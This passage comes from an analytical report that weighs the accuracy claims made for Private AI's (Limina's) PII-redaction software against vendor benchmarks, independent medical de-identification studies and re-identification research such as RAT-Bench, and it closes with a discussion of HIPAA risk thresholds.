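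The technology distributor Macnica sells the product in Japan. It recommends the product for preparing data for analysis and for cleaning prompts before they go to an outside language model, and says the product recognizes Japanese addresses, phone numbers and "My Number" identity numbers. Macnica has a reason to praise a product it sells, and it names no Japanese customers. Its page mentions a 2023 award and still uses the name Private AI, so the page probably dates from between 2023 and early 2026. Macnica describes the containers as compliant with Japanese, European and US privacy law, but compliance also depends on which details the customer removes and what it does with the rest.

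## How good is the evidence that it is more accurate?

In the company's own tests, Private AI's software misses far less personal information than its competitors' tools. No published independent test seems to include the software. A buyer therefore has to judge how well the company designed its tests and whether outsiders get similar results for the competitors' tools.

### Precision, recall and F1

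Suppose a batch of the hospital's notes contains 100 personal details. A tool flags 120 items, of which 90 are personal details and 30 are ordinary words. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 0.90, and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 0.75. Its F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

A tool with a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.90 would have the same F1, but it would leave 25 details in the notes instead of ten. *The Specialization Gap* (Thaine, 2025) puts recall first because a missed detail can lead to a data breach, identity theft or legal trouble. That is sensible for a privacy tool, but recall means little without precision, since a tool could reach perfect recall by deleting every word.

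### The company's comparison with its rivals

Thaine's article compares Private AI with Amazon Comprehend, Azure Cognitive Services, Google DLP and Presidio. The other four missed between 13.8 and 46.5 percent of the PII, while Private AI missed between 0.2 and 7 percent on the same datasets. The article came out in October 2025, but according to a footnote, the company last ran the comparison in October 2024, so the results are more than two years old.

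Private AI's *How to Properly Benchmark PII Detection Solutions* (2025) describes the test, which used about 45,000 words of English text. Annotators labelled the PII by hand and checked it at least three times. The company compared its tool with each rival only on the types of PII that both detect. It scored the results word by word because tools disagree about where a detail ends. For example, in "61 years old", Private AI labels only the number as an age, while some other tools include "years".

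Counting only the types of information that both tools label is fair to Private AI's rivals. Amazon's tool has no label for account numbers, for example, so Private AI left them out of that comparison. This rule may even understate Private AI's advantage, because it excludes any quasi-identifiers that only Private AI detects.

The labels are a bigger concern. Whoever labels the test text decides what counts as PII, and Private AI's annotators presumably followed the same rules for the test as for the company's training data. That would give its models an advantage over rivals' models that weren't trained on those rules. The company says it keeps changing its larger internal test set so that its models don't fit it too closely, but this wouldn't remove that advantage.

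The company offers the data and scoring software only to customers and "serious prospects" who ask. A hospital considering the product could rerun the test on current versions, but an outside researcher may not be able to.

The English results also don't show how accurate the software is in the roughly fifty other languages it handles. Private AI says its internal test set contains a lot of multilingual text, but gives no results for that text.

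*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes Presidio as a hybrid that uses rules such as regexes for details with a fixed structure and an NER model for names. The comparison therefore doesn't test trained models against regexes alone, and doing better than Presidio only indirectly supports the company's argument against fixed patterns.

An earlier test, from 2021, was much smaller. It used 3,000 words of informal conversation about health, in texts of 120 to 512 words, so there were at most 25 texts. It is the only test described on Private AI's page *Detect, anonymize & replace PII with less than half the error rate*, and Limina's 2026 Product Hunt listing still includes almost the same claim. The newer comparison supports the claim better, because Private AI's worst miss rate, 7 percent, is about half its rivals' best.

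### What does "99.5%" mean?

The Product Hunt listing also advertises "99.5%+ accuracy" in more than 52 languages. The figure is at least three years old, because it appears in an undated Private AI flyer that lists 42 languages, and the company was already advertising 52 in 2023. Neither the listing nor the flyer defines "accuracy". The software review site TrustRadius reports a narrower company claim of 99.5 percent accuracy on physicians' conversations, which would be weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of text.

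If accuracy means the share of all words the software classifies correctly, the figure is less impressive than it sounds. In one set of British hospital records, 3.65 percent of the words were PII. A program that flagged nothing would be 96.35 percent accurate on those records, and a program with 99.5 percent accuracy could still miss 14 percent of the PII.

If accuracy means recall, the software would miss only one personal detail in 200, but in Thaine's comparison it missed up to 14 in 200.

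### Armilla's assessment and warranty

In September 2024, Graciano's *Independent Review Certifies Private AI’s PII Identification Model as Secure and Reliable* (2024) announced the results of an assessment by Armilla AI, a company that evaluates and insures AI systems. Armilla AI's *Private AI’s PII Redaction Model* (2024) states that Private AI commissioned the assessment and supplied some of the test data. Armilla added its own data and data from other sources.

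Armilla reported that the software exceeded every target and showed no significant bias between names from different demographic groups, but published neither the targets nor any accuracy figures. When Armilla added spelling and scanning errors to the text, the software's performance fell in proportion to the errors. Armilla called this "an exceptionally high degree of resilience", which seems generous, because many ordinary tools might decline in the same way.

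The only accuracy figure comes from Private AI, which said in its announcement that the software missed "less than 1%" of PII in a 109,000-word test. But this is a percentage of all the words in the test, so the software could have missed up to 1,090 words of PII. That would be 10 percent of the PII if a tenth of the words were PII, or 27 percent if the share was 3.65 percent, as in the British records.

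The true figure may be much lower, but the claim doesn't distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one. At the British density, a rival tool that missed 13.8 percent of the PII would miss only 0.5 percent of all words, and its maker could make the same claim. A year later, Private AI warned in a post on its method that this kind of measure "hides the true performance of the model".

The warranty is more persuasive in one respect, because insurers stand to lose money if the software does badly. Armilla promises to compensate Private AI's customers if the software underperforms, and the insurers Swiss Re, Chaucer and Greenlight Re back the promise. However, neither Armilla nor Private AI says how badly the software has to perform before a customer gets paid, or how much the customer would receive. Insurers could safely cover a mediocre tool if they set the required performance low enough.

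### What outside tests show about the rivals

Outside tests give some support to Thaine's criticism of the general-purpose cloud tools. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports how well four tools found Social Security numbers in a sample of 1,773 documents. Azure's language service missed about 30 percent of the documents that contained one, Amazon's missed 23 percent, Google missed 7 percent and Presidio missed 3 percent. Google and Presidio did much better here than Private AI's rivals did in Thaine's comparison, but Social Security numbers have a fixed format, which suits Presidio's rules.

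The results for medical text are less favourable to Private AI. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) tested nine systems on 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals, in which two clinicians had labelled the PII. The 3.65 percent figure comes from this study. The table shows some of the results, with the agreement between the clinicians for comparison.

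| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician against the other | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| Microsoft Azure de-identification service | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.939 |
| AnonCAT, adapted to the hospitals' records | 0.978 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3 8B with five examples | 0.077 | 0.990 | 0.198 |

Llama 3 had the highest recall of the four systems, but more than 90 percent of what it removed was not PII. Azure missed 5 percent of the PII, whereas Private AI's *Healthcare and Medical Data* claims that competing products miss 15 to 33 percent in medical text. Part of the difference is probably because Kuo and colleagues tested Microsoft's dedicated de-identification service, while Private AI tested Azure Cognitive Services, a general-purpose product. Thaine may be right that specialised tools beat general ones, but a hospital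 also needs to know whether Private AI beats the other specialised tools.

The British test has its own serious gap, because only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients and almost all the rest belonged to staff. It therefore provides little evidence of how well Azure would find Maria Keller's name. Very high accuracy is also hard to verify. The clinicians disagreed only when one of them had overlooked a detail, but this happened often enough that a single clinician's labels could not reliably distinguish 99 percent recall from 99.5 percent. Private AI took a good precaution by checking its labels repeatedly.

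Other vendors also publish tests that favour their own products. Tonic.ai's *AI model benchmarks* (2026) puts its tool ahead of the main cloud services, and Polygraf AI claims in its *Sensitive Information Detection Benchmark* that its tool produces 70 percent fewer false positives than those services. Academic developers get similar results. In *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training* (2025), the researchers' own model had an F1 of 0.960 on synthetic radiology reports, against 0.632 for Google's service. Developers can get such results honestly, because they naturally test on the kind of text they built their tools for. But coming first in its developer's own test is weak evidence that a tool is the best on the market.

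### OpenAI's Privacy Filter and language models

OpenAI's free Privacy Filter shows how much a developer's figures can change when somebody else chooses the test text. It looks for only eight broad categories of information. OpenAI reported 98 percent recall and an F1 score of 96 percent on a public set of synthetic text.

OpenAI then corrected errors in the test's labels, which raised F1 to 97.43 percent. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), it found many of these errors by reviewing cases the model had apparently got wrong. This method tends to favour the model, because reviewers are less likely to notice a detail that both the model and the original labels missed.

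In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model on 32 datasets. On synthetic medical consultations, its recall was 82 percent and its precision only 32 percent, for an F1 of 0.464. The scoring counted a name with one extra character as an error, so these figures probably understate how much the model would hide. Under the same rule, Presidio had an F1 of 0.273, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.702 and a recall of 95 percent.

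Privacy Filter did worst on names in Cyrillic and Arabic script, with F1 scores below 0.04. Those texts were encyclopedic and probably named many public figures, whose names OpenAI designed the model to leave in, so the scores exaggerate the problem. But the model did about ten times better on English names in the same kind of text, which is a good reason to ask for separate results in each language.

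Uppala did not test Private AI's software. Thaine's comparison included no general language models, and Privacy Filter came out too late to be in it. Models newer than GPT-4o may well find more, so a buyer can't tell from Private AI's lead over the tools of October 2024 whether it still leads.

### From single details to whole documents

Even software with very high recall leaves personal details in many documents. If it finds 99.5 percent of details and a hospital note contains 20, the chance that it finds them all is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 90 percent. About one note in ten would still contain at least one detail. At 93 percent recall, Private AI's worst result in Thaine's comparison, about three notes in four would still contain one.

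This calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, because a tool that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again in the same note. The missed details would then fall in fewer notes.

A test on British reports of drug side effects also shows that a count of missed details doesn't measure how many people are at risk. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, a trained model redacted 71 reports that contained names, but 13 of them still contained at least part of a name. Experts judged that ten of the 13 leaks, such as a pair of initials, would not help anyone identify the person, while two were indirect identifiers and one was a direct identifier.

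### Can someone still identify the patient?

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured that risk directly. They took the characteristics of real but anonymous people from US census data and added invented names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. GPT-4.1 then wrote texts about these people, such as transcripts of medical appointments. Each text in the main test contained one direct identifier and five quasi-identifiers, such as date of birth, occupation and marital status.

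After a de-identification tool processed a text, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to try to work out the missing details. If it recovered the direct identifier, they counted the person as re-identified. Otherwise, they used population statistics to estimate the chance of picking out the right person from the quasi-identifiers, and did the same if that chance was above one in five. The table shows the percentage of people re-identified, by how the text expressed their details.

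| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Quasi-identifiers only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Average of all tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

In a separate test with one direct identifier and no quasi-identifiers, GPT-4.1 missed the identifier only 1 percent of the time. In the main test, 26 percent of people were still identifiable after GPT-4.1 processed texts with details in standard form. Most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. Recall doesn't measure how identifiable people remain, because it counts a missed gender and a missed date of birth equally, although the date of birth narrows the search far more.

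Implied details are even harder to find. If Keller mentions marking her pupils' homework, a reader can guess that she teaches, even though the note never states her occupation. Azure had the lowest overall risk, but it often achieved this by also deleting harmless text.

The researchers chose people whose quasi-identifiers would be enough to pick them out of the US population with at least 90 percent confidence, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary patients.

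RAT-Bench didn't test Private AI's software, but one result suggests that the software's long list of entity types could be an advantage. The researchers tested a system that repeatedly rewrites a text until an attacking model can no longer infer the details. When they gave it the exact list of details to hide, 2 percent of people could be re-identified from texts in standard form, compared with 56 percent when they gave it Presidio's list of types. Thaine's comparison can't show this advantage, because it leaves out every type that the rival doesn't detect.

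The researchers also tested three of the tools in Spanish and Chinese. Azure and GPT-4.1 did about as well as in English, but Presidio's re-identification rate rose from 48 percent in English to 88 percent in Spanish and 86 percent in Chinese.

### Thaine's 0.04 percent target

In her 2026 interview with HLTH, Thaine said the goal is to keep the risk of re-identification below 0.04 percent. The published summary doesn't explain where the number comes from or whether Limina's customers achieve it.

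It is not a legal limit. Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify data either by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying someone is "very small", or by following the Safe Harbor method, which requires removing a fixed list of identifiers and having no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS, the US health department, says that no single number defines "very small", because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can find out.

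The figure does appear in the HHS guidance, in an example of low risk. About 0.04 percent of US residents are the only person with their combination of birth year, sex and first three ZIP code digits. With the full date of birth and all five ZIP code digits, the share rises to more than half. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* also gives 0.04 percent as the share of people who are unique in data that meets the Safe Harbor standard. This is probably the origin of Thaine's target.

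To identify the person behind a unique record, an attacker still needs another source that links the details to a name. *De-identifying a public use microdata file* cites an attack on Safe Harbor data in which researchers could identify only 0.01 percent of the records with certainty.

More importantly, the 0.04 percent estimate assumes that the hospital has already removed the names and other listed identifiers. It doesn't account for identifiers that software misses, or for free text that also gives a patient's job and medication. If each note contains 20 direct identifiers and any one of them would reveal the patient, keeping the risk below 0.04 percent would require a recall of about 99.998 percent. Few notes contain that many direct identifiers, and access controls can reduce the risk further, but 99.5 percent recall alone would not be nearly enough.
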